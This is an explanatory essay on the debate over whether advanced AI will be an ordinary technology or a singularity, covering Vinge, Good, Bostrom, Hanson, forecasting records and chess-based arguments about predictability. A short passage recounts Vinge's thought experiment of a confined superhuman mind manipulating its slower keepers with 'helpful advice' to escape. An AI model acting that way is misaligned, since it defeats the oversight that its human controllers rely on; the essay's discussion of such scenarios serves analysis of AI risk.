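# Is advanced AI ordinary technology or an unpredictable singularity?

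## What the disagreement is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that people do with their minds, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or writing a program. People who build and study these systems have disagreed for decades about where progress will lead. Some expect AI to change the world roughly as electricity or the internet did, over many years and through existing institutions. Others expect machines to become smarter than people and bring about the singularity, a supposed break in history after which past experience is no longer a guide.

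The case for ordinary technology is mostly an argument from history. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) summarizes it in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Railroads brought bubbles and monopolies, the combustion engine took away farm work, coal mining was dangerous until regulators caught up, and locksmiths and lockpickers have tried to outdo each other for centuries without catastrophe. On this view, AI will bring the same troubles and societies will cope as they did before, partly because they will have time. Diffusion, the spread of an invention through firms, institutions and daily life, is slow. Thompson thought much of the evidence in May 2026 fitted this view. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, GDP growth was average, unemployment was under 5 percent, and radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate, had rising employment and pay.

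The case for a break rests on AI's ability to help improve itself, which railroads lacked. AI is software, and AI systems now write software, so they can do some of the research that improves AI. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement. If it is strong enough, it leads to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and their abilities grow at a runaway pace. The result would be superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of this kind of self-improvement arriving by 2028 at 60 percent, according to Thompson.

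Neither of these pictures fits an intermediate case well. Suppose that AI remains moderately capable for some years, meaning that it does much skilled human work but not all of it, is unreliable on long tasks, and may exceed people in some fields. Suppose also that it is mind-like, in the sense that people can usefully predict its behaviour by ascribing goals, beliefs and plans to it, whether or not it is conscious. Companies already use such systems as agents, which pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A company that has trained one model can run as many copies of it at once as its computers allow. This has no precedent in electricity, and it does not require superintelligence. For example, if ten thousand copies each attempt a day-long task and half of them fail, about five thousand tasks are still completed, although someone has to check which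 ones.

The systems of late 2026 look a good deal like this, because their ability is so uneven. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, the best system solved about 5 percent at the launch in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the set, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Systems are less reliable on long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May, and warned that its tasks cannot give reliable readings above that. Sixteen hours is two working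 days, but a model still fails about half the tasks at its horizon. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported in September that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

### Three ways to call AI ordinary

"It's just software" can express at least three different claims, and evidence against one may leave the others untouched.

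Some people mean that AI does not work well. Thompson quotes the researcher François Chollet, who says AI still "cannot operate without supervision" and cannot do any single job from 2022 from end to end, not even a translator's. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports a reason the economist Daron Acemoglu has given to expect such limits. Where nobody can measure the desired outcome well, as in management or design, a model has to learn from what people did in similar situations, and Acemoglu does not expect it to do better than they did. New results threaten this claim more than the other two. The general claim that AI works badly is hard to reconcile with the mathematics scores. The narrower version has held up better, and Acemoglu's reasoning even fits the uneven results, since anyone with the training can check a proof but nobody can quickly judge a management decision.

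A different claim is that AI is a mere tool, however well it works. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2020) separates questions about AI systems as objects, which people make and use, from questions about AI systems as subjects, whose own conduct ethics might govern. On the mere-tool view, only the questions about objects are real. A chess program that beats every human player is still a tool, and its owner is responsible for what it does. The philosopher John Searle gave a deeper version of this view, arguing that genuine intelligence may need a biological basis. Benchmark scores cannot refute his claim, because it is about what kind of thing a system is. But if a system is mind-like, so that engineers can best predict its behavior by asking what it is trying to achieve, then "tool" is a poor description for practical purposes, even if Searle is right about the metaphysics.

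Thompson sets the third claim against superintelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call AI a normal technology, meaning a general-purpose technology like electricity that is important but under human control and slow to take effect. Someone with this view can accept every test result in the paragraph on current ability. Evidence against it would be firms and governments quickly handing over real work to AI, or people losing control when that happens. The view also fits poorly with the claim that AI does not work well, because electricity works very well.

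### Three meanings of "singularity"

The other side's key word is at least as slippery. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise the singularity as the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had described it, and thirteen of them did, as Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, recounts. One of the thirteen was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who complained that different authors, and sometimes one author on different days, used the word for different things. His list, which Tyler, in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, reproduces, has three entries:

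- **Verticality**: a time at which technology develops extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence**: the creation of AI that surpasses humans.
- **Unpredictability**: a time beyond which people can forecast nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Bostrom's other name for this is the prediction horizon.

Whether Bostrom believes in the singularity depends on which meaning is used. He has long thought superintelligence is likely to prove feasible, but he doubted that it would make the future entirely unpredictable. Vinge, replying to him in 1998, acknowledged that Bostrom had made a case that humans could understand superhuman minds. A critic who refutes the prediction horizon has therefore not addressed Bostrom's reasons for expecting superintelligence.

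In his reply, Vinge reduced his idea to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and the progress after it would be harder to understand than any before. He treated verticality as a likely side effect rather than a central part of the idea.

The word "singularity" is also mathematically confusing. Tyler objects that exponential growth, the kind futurists usually invoke, has no singular point. If a quantity $x$ grows in proportion to its size, $dx/dt = kx$, then $x = x_0 e^{kt}$, which is finite at every date and has the same shape at every point on the curve. A true singularity requires faster growth. If growth is proportional to the square of the size, $dx/dt = kx^2$, then $x = 1/(k(T-t))$, which goes to infinity at the finite date $T$. No real quantity does that, so the equation must fail before $T$. Vinge conceded in his reply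 that the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness. In a later lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he explained that he meant the word more loosely, as a place where a regularity breaks down, or where the rules change so much that what lies beyond is harder to know. Tyler would drop the word and keep "intelligence explosion", which is older and describes more exactly what most of these authors mean.

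### Where the idea came from

Speculation about runaway technology is older than computers. Fisher and Severini trace it to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later extended the law to thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The word "singularity" entered the debate through the mathematician John von Neumann. After his death, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Von Neumann does not seem to have had thinking machines in mind. In Bostrom's terms, his remark combines verticality with a hint of unpredictability but does not include superintelligence.

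The argument for a singularity draws on the work of the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the year 2000. He was wrong about the date, but that does not settle whether the argument is right. The argument also has a gap, because a machine that can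 design a better machine need not produce an explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Good favored building such a machine, and his paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building one early.

Vinge joined the two strands. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* is a piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was partly describing a problem he had as a writer, since he could no longer write a believable story set a century ahead without putting a nuclear war in between to slow things down. In 2001 he said he differed from von Neumann on the cause, which for von Neumann was progress itself becoming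 too advanced to follow, and for him was technology creating something smarter than a human.

The version of the idea that spread came from Vinge's 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He also rejected the view that AI would be a mere tool, arguing that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, archived by Elon University, he called things past the singularity "completely unknowable". By 1998 he was mainly defending a milder claim.

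Vinge's 1993 paper also briefly addresses the middle case. He considered superhumanity the essence of the singularity, and without it he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". That is close to what someone who expects AI to spread slowly would say. But his second route to the singularity, a network that becomes more than its parts, suggests that one could still happen even if no single machine is a genius.

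### A disagreement about history

Fisher and Severini, who work on politics at Georgetown University, argue that "transformationalists" and "skeptics" disagree less about AI itself than about how technology changes history. They divide each camp into strong and weak versions by how much certainty its members claim. Strong transformationalists think radical change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics make long-range forecasts but reach different conclusions from the transformationalists, while strong skeptics think such forecasts are not worth making. Acemoglu, for example, refused to forecast more than ten years ahead.

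The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis predict opposite futures from largely the same data, and they don't disagree about any fact about computers. Much of the data in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* came from Modis's research. Kurzweil concedes that each technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then leveling off, but he argues that a steeper curve follows each plateau, so overall growth stays exponential. Modis answers that anything under competition meets limits, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential.

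Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions, none of which they think can be settled by scientific proof. The first is whether innovations grow faster than bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold up progress until somebody finds a way round them. If bottlenecks grow faster, the world stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth stays roughly steady. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier and something like a singularity follows. The second question is whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, and the third is how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast.

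That last step goes too far. The authors interpreted the work of prominent writers and did not survey the field, so they cannot show how most researchers reason. One of their own examples also suggests that some of these assumptions can be tested and found wrong. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72 percent, but American use is now near 92 percent. The question about biology also matters less than it seems, because a system that does a skilled person's work has the same effect on that person's employer whether or not it is "really" intelligent. Finally, the authors were writing in January 2025. Scores on FrontierMath have risen since then, and as a result part of the disagreement is again about machines.

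Their finding still explains why better test scores have not ended the argument, and it also matters for policy. Vinge argued in 1993 that banning superhuman AI would only ensure that somebody else built it first. Fisher and Severini reply that if superhuman AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Governments that doubt it is inevitable have more room to act. Without picking a side, they can invest in resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from harms it cannot foresee.

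## The claim that the world after superhuman AI cannot be predicted

Vinge took the most extreme position on how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast. He expected superhuman minds to create a horizon beyond which prediction would be impossible. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to steer towards one version of it over another, because they could not anticipate the effects of their actions.

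### Vinge's argument step by step

Vinge did not lay out his 1993 argument as a list. Written as one, with premise 3 added because he left it unstated, it goes like this:

1. Technology will soon create minds with greater than human intelligence.
2. Those minds will drive progress. Progress will become much faster, and it will include the creation of still more intelligent minds in still shorter times.
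3. People's models of the future come from a past in which human minds drove all technical progress.
4. The new minds will differ from human minds about as much as human minds differ from those of animals.
5. Therefore, once such minds exist, people will have to discard their models, and what follows will be unknowable to them.

Vinge supported premise 2 with an argument about simulation. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection, which works only through trials in the real world. Humans can run "what if" questions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would bring another jump of the same kind.

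Vinge's premises show at most that people will lose their models of how progress happens and of what the most capable minds will do. People could still predict the tides, for example. To conclude that the world after superhuman AI cannot be predicted, Vinge also needed to assume that everything worth forecasting will depend on the new minds' decisions. That is plausible only if those minds are very powerful as well as very intelligent.

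Vinge also offered his own trouble with writing about the future as evidence, and claimed that more and more science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". But writing a story takes more than forecasting does. Some people forecast interest rates quite well, for example, but could not write convincing dialogue for a meeting of central bankers. A story needs characters whose motives a reader can follow, and in a talk for the computing conference USENIX, Vinge (2005) said it was nearly impossible to write a fun story about characters who are slipping beyond human understanding.

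The comparison with physics is weaker than it sounds. The equations of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, break down at the center of a black hole. But Vinge said in 1998 that where the simple model fails, a more complicated description becomes necessary, which implies that the future can still be described. Black holes are also predictable in some respects. Astronomers can calculate a star's orbit around a black hole from the black hole's mass, although no accepted theory describes what happens at the center.

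Vinge mixes three separate arguments: that a lesser mind cannot foresee what a greater one will do, that change will become too fast for people to follow, and that the rules by which society works will stop applying. One can be true without another. A chess computer is a greater mind within chess but does not change society's rules. Those rules can also be replaced without any greater mind, as in a political revolution.

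### Whether people could understand a greater mind

The argument about lesser and greater minds rests mostly on a comparison with animals. Hanson and Vinge debated this comparison in a discussion that Hanson organised in 1998, using goldfish as the example. If the new minds are to people as people are to goldfish, there seems little hope of understanding them.

Hanson replied that intelligence is not a single scale on which each creature is incomprehensible to those below it. Goldfish cannot understand people because they cannot think abstractly, whereas humans with general language and a good stock of concepts can follow an explanation of almost anything, even if slowly. Groups of people also manage systems that none of their members fully understands. Describing the most competitive new minds might require concepts that nobody has yet developed, but Hanson saw little reason to think that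 people could not learn them.

When the debate continued by email that September, the programmer Hal Finney accepted the comparison with insects but argued that people might still predict the simple things about superhuman minds that matter to them (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Insects do not understand people, but their crude models of the world work well enough for dealing with them. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans, and so escapes some nets. Lice and cockroaches live off human beings without any idea of what a human being is. However, a butterfly's model does not cover a farmer with a crop sprayer, who may be a greater danger than a person with a net.

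Damien Sullivan, another participant, argued that people already live among superhuman minds of a sort. He had heard that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747, yet a company builds them, and its chief executive makes decisions based on more processing than any human could do. If companies count as superhuman minds, he wrote, the singularity has already happened. His argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a thing must be unpredictable if its inner workings can't be understood. It is a weaker guide to superintelligence, because companies are made of people, and their customers and regulators are also people, who understand what people want.

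Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favored the strong claim, but he had come to find a more moderate picture plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person and sits on top of an enormous amount of unconscious processing. Such a mind would be like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge settled for the weaker claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson found little to object to in that phrase and said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". The best-known advocate of the literal claim therefore stopped supporting it fairly early.

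Defenders can give a better reply, that understanding in principle may not help anyone in practice. On the forum LessWrong, DragonGod asked whether an AI could think a thought that no human could ever understand. A respondent answered that he had no idea, and that the question did not matter for the risk from AI. He gave the example of a medieval lord facing a technologist who makes gunpowder. The lord has a normal human brain and could have learned the chemistry, but he will not learn it during the siege. This reply seems right to both methodical forecasters and doubters, because Hanson's case depends on people having time to be taught.

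### Predicting the result without the moves

A forecaster may not need to understand a greater mind, if the question is only what it will achieve. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has pressed this point against the strong form of Vinge's claim. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted talk of the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one. LessWrong matches them to their best-known representatives:

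| School | Representative | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Kurzweil | Technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict it fairly well |
| Event Horizon | Vinge | Nobody can predict what follows the creation of smarter minds, because that would take a mind equally smart |
| Intelligence Explosion | Good | Minds that improve minds form a feedback loop that runs away to superintelligence |

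The Event Horizon school is named after the boundary around a black hole from inside which no light escapes. Its core claim, that smarter minds would make the future much stranger than extrapolation suggests, is compatible with the core claims of the other two schools. The strong claims conflict, because if technology follows smooth and predictable curves through the arrival of superintelligence, then no prediction horizon exists. An intelligence explosion depends on whether AI research feeds on itself strongly enough, and the event horizon claim is about what forecasters can know, so someone can expect the explosion and still expect to predict some of its results.

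Chess shows how an outcome can be easier to predict than the moves that lead to it. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997, according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives a short proof that Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted all its moves. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as it did by making the same moves, and the programmers did not play that well. But they knew that it would try to win, so they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that as a chess program gets stronger, an observer becomes surer that it will win and less sure of what it will do next.

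The Elo system, which chess players use to rate their strength, puts a number on this. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players have $d = 0$ and an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. For a lead of 800 points, $10^{-800/400} = 10^{-2} = 0.01$, so $E = 1/1.01$, or about 0.99. The stronger player should collect about 99 points from 100 games. In a match of six games, if none is drawn and each is independent of the others, the weaker player's chance of winning at least four is about one in seven million.

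This formula doesn't use the position on the board. Someone who knows only the two ratings can be very confident about who will win the match without knowing whether the next move will be with a knight or a bishop. Present-day engines are a better example of this than Deep Blue, whose score of 3.5 out of 6 corresponds to a lead of only about 58 points, too small to justify confidence about that match. *Four Data Science Curveballs*, a set of slides on the statistics of chess, calls present-day engines "vastly stronger than all human players" even on ordinary hardware.

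Confidence about the result comes from knowing what kind of process chooses the moves. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* observes that players can be equally unsure of the next move and still have very different expectations about the result. A player cannot predict the next move of a top chess engine or of an opponent who chooses legal moves at random, but should expect to lose to the engine and easily beat the random opponent.

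Moderately capable systems fall between these two opponents. An observer cannot predict every step of an agent that fails half of its long tasks, and cannot be confident of the result either. Running many copies makes the overall result somewhat easier to predict. If ten thousand copies each have an even chance of finishing a task, and their failures are independent, then between 4,900 and 5,100 will succeed about 95% of the time. But copies of one model can share a flaw, and if one input makes all of them fail, the average success rate will not predict how many succeed that day.

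### Where society differs from chess

The chess argument works only if the goal is known. Deep Blue's rating helps predict how a game will end because everybody knows it is trying to give checkmate, but people may not know what a superintelligence is trying to achieve. Bostrom argued in 1998 that people will build these minds and can influence their values, so a forecaster should study what the likely builders want. He recognised that this works only if the builders do not make a serious mistake, and that even someone who knew the goal might be unable to work out what sort of world would best fulfil it.

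Chess also has fixed rules and a narrow definition of the result, so a win counts the same however many pieces the winner lost. In society, people care about side effects. The main concern of *What is Vingean uncertainty?* is that people could predict that a superintelligence would achieve its goals without being able to predict the damage its methods would do. If everyone were certain that a system would cure a disease, they would know that patients would recover, but not who would own the cure or what the system would use up in finding it. Capable players in society can also change the rules, by lobbying for a new law or inventing something that no law covers.

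Finally, an Elo rating summarises a player's results in many past games against opponents of known strength. Nobody has such a record for contests between humanity and a superintelligence, so the 800 points have to come from an argument instead of data.

One response is to make society more like chess by limiting what the system can do. This works perfectly in simple games. Someone who has memorised every line of noughts and crosses will never lose to any opponent. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines by rules or physical barriers and examining their results before using them. Vinge doubted that such confinement could last. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoner would surely, over some years of their own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.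 His example again depends on a very large gap in ability, so it does not rule out making a moderately capable system predictable by restricting its tools.

### Change that is too fast to follow

Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition takes days or hours, from a soft takeoff that takes years. In September 1998 he ranked a very hard takeoff first among the possibilities, and second, no singularity at all because programmers never learn to manage complexity. He also said it would be "really foolish" to bet on any of this.

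Speed alone does not make the future unpredictable. The school that Yudkowsky calls Accelerating Change expects extremely fast change and thinks it can predict it. Faster progress does reduce how many years ahead a forecaster can predict. Suppose a forecaster's models work for as much progress as the world now makes in twenty years. If progress becomes ten times faster, the same models work for only two years. The forecaster can still foresee as many inventions as before, but a parliament that needs three years to pass a law will always be legislating for a world that its experts could not foresee. This is a serious problem for government, but it grows by degrees, and there is no particular speed at which prediction suddenly becomes impossible.

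Hanson, an economist, disputed the idea that smarter or faster minds would bring such speed. Finney and colleagues reproduce two of his objections. First, the rate of progress rose enormously over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, although human brains ran no faster. Second, processors became vastly faster over the following century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might matter only above some threshold, and that in 1998 the world's total computing power was still too small to make a difference. His claim about 1998 has held up reasonably well, but his reply does not show where the threshold is.

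The philosopher Max More made a different objection, which is close to the case for AI as an ordinary technology. He argued that even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments, raise money and win the cooperation of slower people and organisations. He expected change to accelerate but these constraints to slow it, producing "a Surge, not a Singularity". Finney imagined a less comfortable version that he called "social shear", in which laboratories produce ideas much faster than society can absorb them and some people push ahead while others hang back. Hanson answered that there have always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice. In both versions, slow diffusion makes daily life easier to forecast than research, which could become unpredictable years before ordinary office work does.

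Vinge's best answer to More is his reply to the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, who thought that superhuman minds would still depend on everyone else for their physical needs. Vinge found it plausible that they would soon have their own infrastructure, in which case slow human institutions would no longer limit them. More's objection is therefore strong while AI systems have to act through human firms, laws and supply chains, but it weakens as they become less dependent on them.

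### Which rules would survive

Vinge wrote in 1993 of "a throwing away of all the previous rules". The rules he had most clearly in mind concerned the self. He thought that if minds can be copied and merged, and can exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, familiar notions of the individual would fail. So would ideas of good and evil, because they assume separate, unchanging minds that communicate slowly. In the email discussion, he used this argument to defend the word "singularity" against "horizon". Mike Lorrey had suggested that the singularity always stays ahead of the observer, since people who become more intelligent can see further. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see it that way. But he compared the change to an embryo becoming a child, which he thought was too large a change to describe as the embryo just moving along to better things.

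This exchange complicates his claim because it makes the prediction horizon depend on who is forecasting. An unaided person and a person with a capable AI assistant could have different horizons in the same year.

Critics replied that some rules are more fundamental than the ones Vinge listed. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed to limits that hold for every possible mind. Relativity appears to rule out signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists used facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Computer scientists have proved that certain problems cannot be solved efficiently. So people can discover limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be. Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain. But Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social and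 political institutions, and physics leaves almost everything about them open.

Economics and biology may further narrow what such a world could be like. A world has finite energy and matter, however clever its inhabitants are. If they want more than there is, they must trade, fight or ration. If some of them copy themselves more than others do, their descendants will become the majority, and selection will favor the traits that caused the copying. Hanson has applied this reasoning to a wide range of possible minds, at greatest length in his later book *The Age of Em*. Bostrom agreed that if many independent agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behavior predictable.

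Yudkowsky gave the strongest answer in his own contribution to the 1998 discussion. He asked whether there would be conflicting goals, limited resources, or more than one agent after the singularity. Scarcity looks hard to abolish, but competition and selection need several parties with different aims. If one system gained control of everything, what happened would depend on its goals, and a theory of markets would be useless. Bostrom himself suspected that there might not be many competitors. Hanson's constraints therefore apply only if there are several parties with different aims. Large numbers of copies do not guarantee this, because a million copies that all pursue one company's aims may behave more like a single agent than like a market.

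Vinge also made a forecast about the world after the singularity, despite his claim that it could not be predicted. A 1996 essay that he attached to his replies compares future minds to bacteria and business corporations. Bacteria exchange genes across very different types, so the losers in their competition still contribute to later solutions, and when a company fails, its knowledge often survives elsewhere. Vinge thought that competition among networked minds might be similar, with minds joining together for a hard problem and then splitting up again. He introduced this, with a joke at his own expense, as one "possible flavor of unknowability". He based the forecast on selection and organisation, which his critics said would carry over into the world after the singularity.

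### Prediction or prophecy

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let people predict its course. He distinguished technological prediction, which tells people what will happen if they take certain steps, from prophecy, which tells them what will happen whatever they do. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* applies this distinction to Vinge's idea and places speculation about the singularity on the border between the two. The singularity is supposed to be a product of human ingenuity, which makes it seem a subject for technological prediction. But it is also supposed to reveal permanent limits to human reason, and many writers present it as the natural outcome of history.

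Vinge's 1993 paper contains both prophecy and a role for human choice. He writes that "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will" and that bans would be futile. A few pages later he writes that people have the freedom to set the initial conditions, which only makes sense if their choices affect the outcome.

Popper's best-known argument against historicism creates a further difficulty. He held that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict future knowledge scientifically, because predicting a discovery in full would mean making it now. This argument has the same form as the proof about Deep Blue's moves, but it does not need a superhuman mind. If it shows that people cannot foresee the world after superintelligence, it also shows that they could never foresee the world after the next major discovery. It also counts against confident dates for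 the singularity, including those given by believers in the prediction horizon, because the singularity would depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

The best defense of the claim is to state it conditionally and say what would count against it, and Vinge did some of this. In 1993 he wrote that if no singularity was coming, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate enough of the design work. In 1998 he added "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the conjecture that software's effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power grows exponentially, $H = H_0e^{kt}$, then $\log H = \log H_0 + kt$, and software would improve by only a fixed amount each year. He did not claim that the conjecture was true, and admitted that he had no measure of "effectiveness".

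Vinge also wrote that if the most powerful systems came from non-deterministic, biological approaches instead of step-by-step engineering, the world was probably headed for the singularity. In that case, he thought, people might best describe such systems in animal terms in ten or fifteen years. He expected people to trust these systems even with life-critical work, as they had long trusted animals, and gave the film dog Lassie as an example. Neural networks, which developers train instead of writing rule by rule, have since become the main approach in much of AI. This is a limited success for Vinge, because the same methods would also produce capable systems that never became superintelligent.

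### Unpredictability as an excuse

Hanson's most pointed complaint was that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept many intelligent people from thinking past a certain date, and that some of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared using the word to ending an inquiry by declaring something the will of God. Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

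Vinge did not quite do so, but he said that he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds, and that such speculation would be "a matter of life and death" if the takeoff was soft. By the middle of September, Hanson had concluded that Vinge meant little more by the singularity than that big changes would follow superhuman minds, and that Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about how soon or how fast this would happen. In an exchange that Hanson quoted, Yudkowsky called Vinge's view correct but too abstract, and said that debate required a specific model with assumptions that people could challenge.

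Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, later tried to supply something of the kind. He divided Vinge's story into three events. In A, people build computers of at least human intelligence within a hundred years. In B, those computers rapidly improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people. In C, this transforms the world beyond recognition. Since each event requires the one before it,

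$$p(C) = p(C \mid B)\,p(B \mid A)\,p(A)$$

Nielsen thought a reasonable person could put $p(A)$ and $p(B \mid A)$ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and $p(C \mid B)$ anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.2 percent, and multiplying the highest gives about 73 percent. He used narrower ranges for people with moderate views and got roughly 1 to 50 percent.

The equation is sound, but the ranges are less reliable than they look. A commenter on Nielsen's essay pointed out that anyone can split a step in two. If each half of the last step also gets a range from 0.2 to 0.9, $p(C \mid B)$ runs from 0.04 to 0.81, and the lowest estimate falls to a fifth of what it was, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Nielsen replied that splitting a step does not change the probabilities themselves, which is true, but the commenter was objecting to how people choose the ranges. The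 exercise is still useful because it makes a skeptic say which step is unlikely and why. However, it only gives a probability that the world will become unrecognisable (C) and does not describe what the world would then be like.

In his 2005 talk, Vinge recommended scenario planning, which means working out several credible futures and watching for early signs of each. He warned against trusting any trend extrapolation, however sophisticated, or any single grand projection. His four scenarios were a catastrophic failure of the world's computers, hardware that stops improving and leaves programmers with old software forever, the singularity, and a state that can use tiny computers to enforce its laws everywhere. He considered the singularity the most likely of the non-disastrous scenarios. He also told the audience to admit that scenarios do not cover every possible surprise, and hoped only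 that they would leave people more flexible than betting everything on one vision of the future.

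## How forecasts about AI have turned out

People have been forecasting the future of AI for more than sixty years. Their record can be used to judge how well people forecast the approach to superhuman minds, but not to test Vinge's prediction horizon directly, because nobody has data from beyond the arrival of such minds. Some forecasters tried to predict when superhuman machines would arrive, and others what AI would be able to do in the meantime or how society would respond. Forecasts of AI's abilities have been the most successful.

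### Dates for superhuman machines

Good's date of 2000 passed without an ultraintelligent machine, and Henry Adams's date of 2025 passed without infinite progress. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years, 2005 to 2030, that readers could hold him to. He based this range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Most participants at a 1992 workshop had agreed that hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's range has about four years left, and Kurzweil's date for the singularity, which Fisher and Severini give as the mid-2040s, is further off. With two forecasts failed and two still open, there are too few to calculate a success rate.

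Several short-range forecasts have already failed. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 as mostly false, though AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of 2025 his company would have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a program that proves theorems in proof-checking software as well as he does, but it did not. Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025, and none did. But in November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the seven. If the proof holds up, it came only about a year later than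 McLau predicted, though with a different company's model.

### What AI would be able to do

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote an essay called "What 2026 Looks Like" about the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo got nearly all of it right. Among the exceptions, AI beat humans at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in late 2022 instead of 2025, and the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024. Alexander worked with Kokotajlo on a later scenario, so he is a friendly reviewer. But Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with Kokotajlo about almost everything to come, also call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

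This essay's accuracy is strong evidence that somebody could forecast AI's abilities five years ahead. It is weaker evidence of how often such forecasts succeed, since people remember the essay partly for being so accurate.

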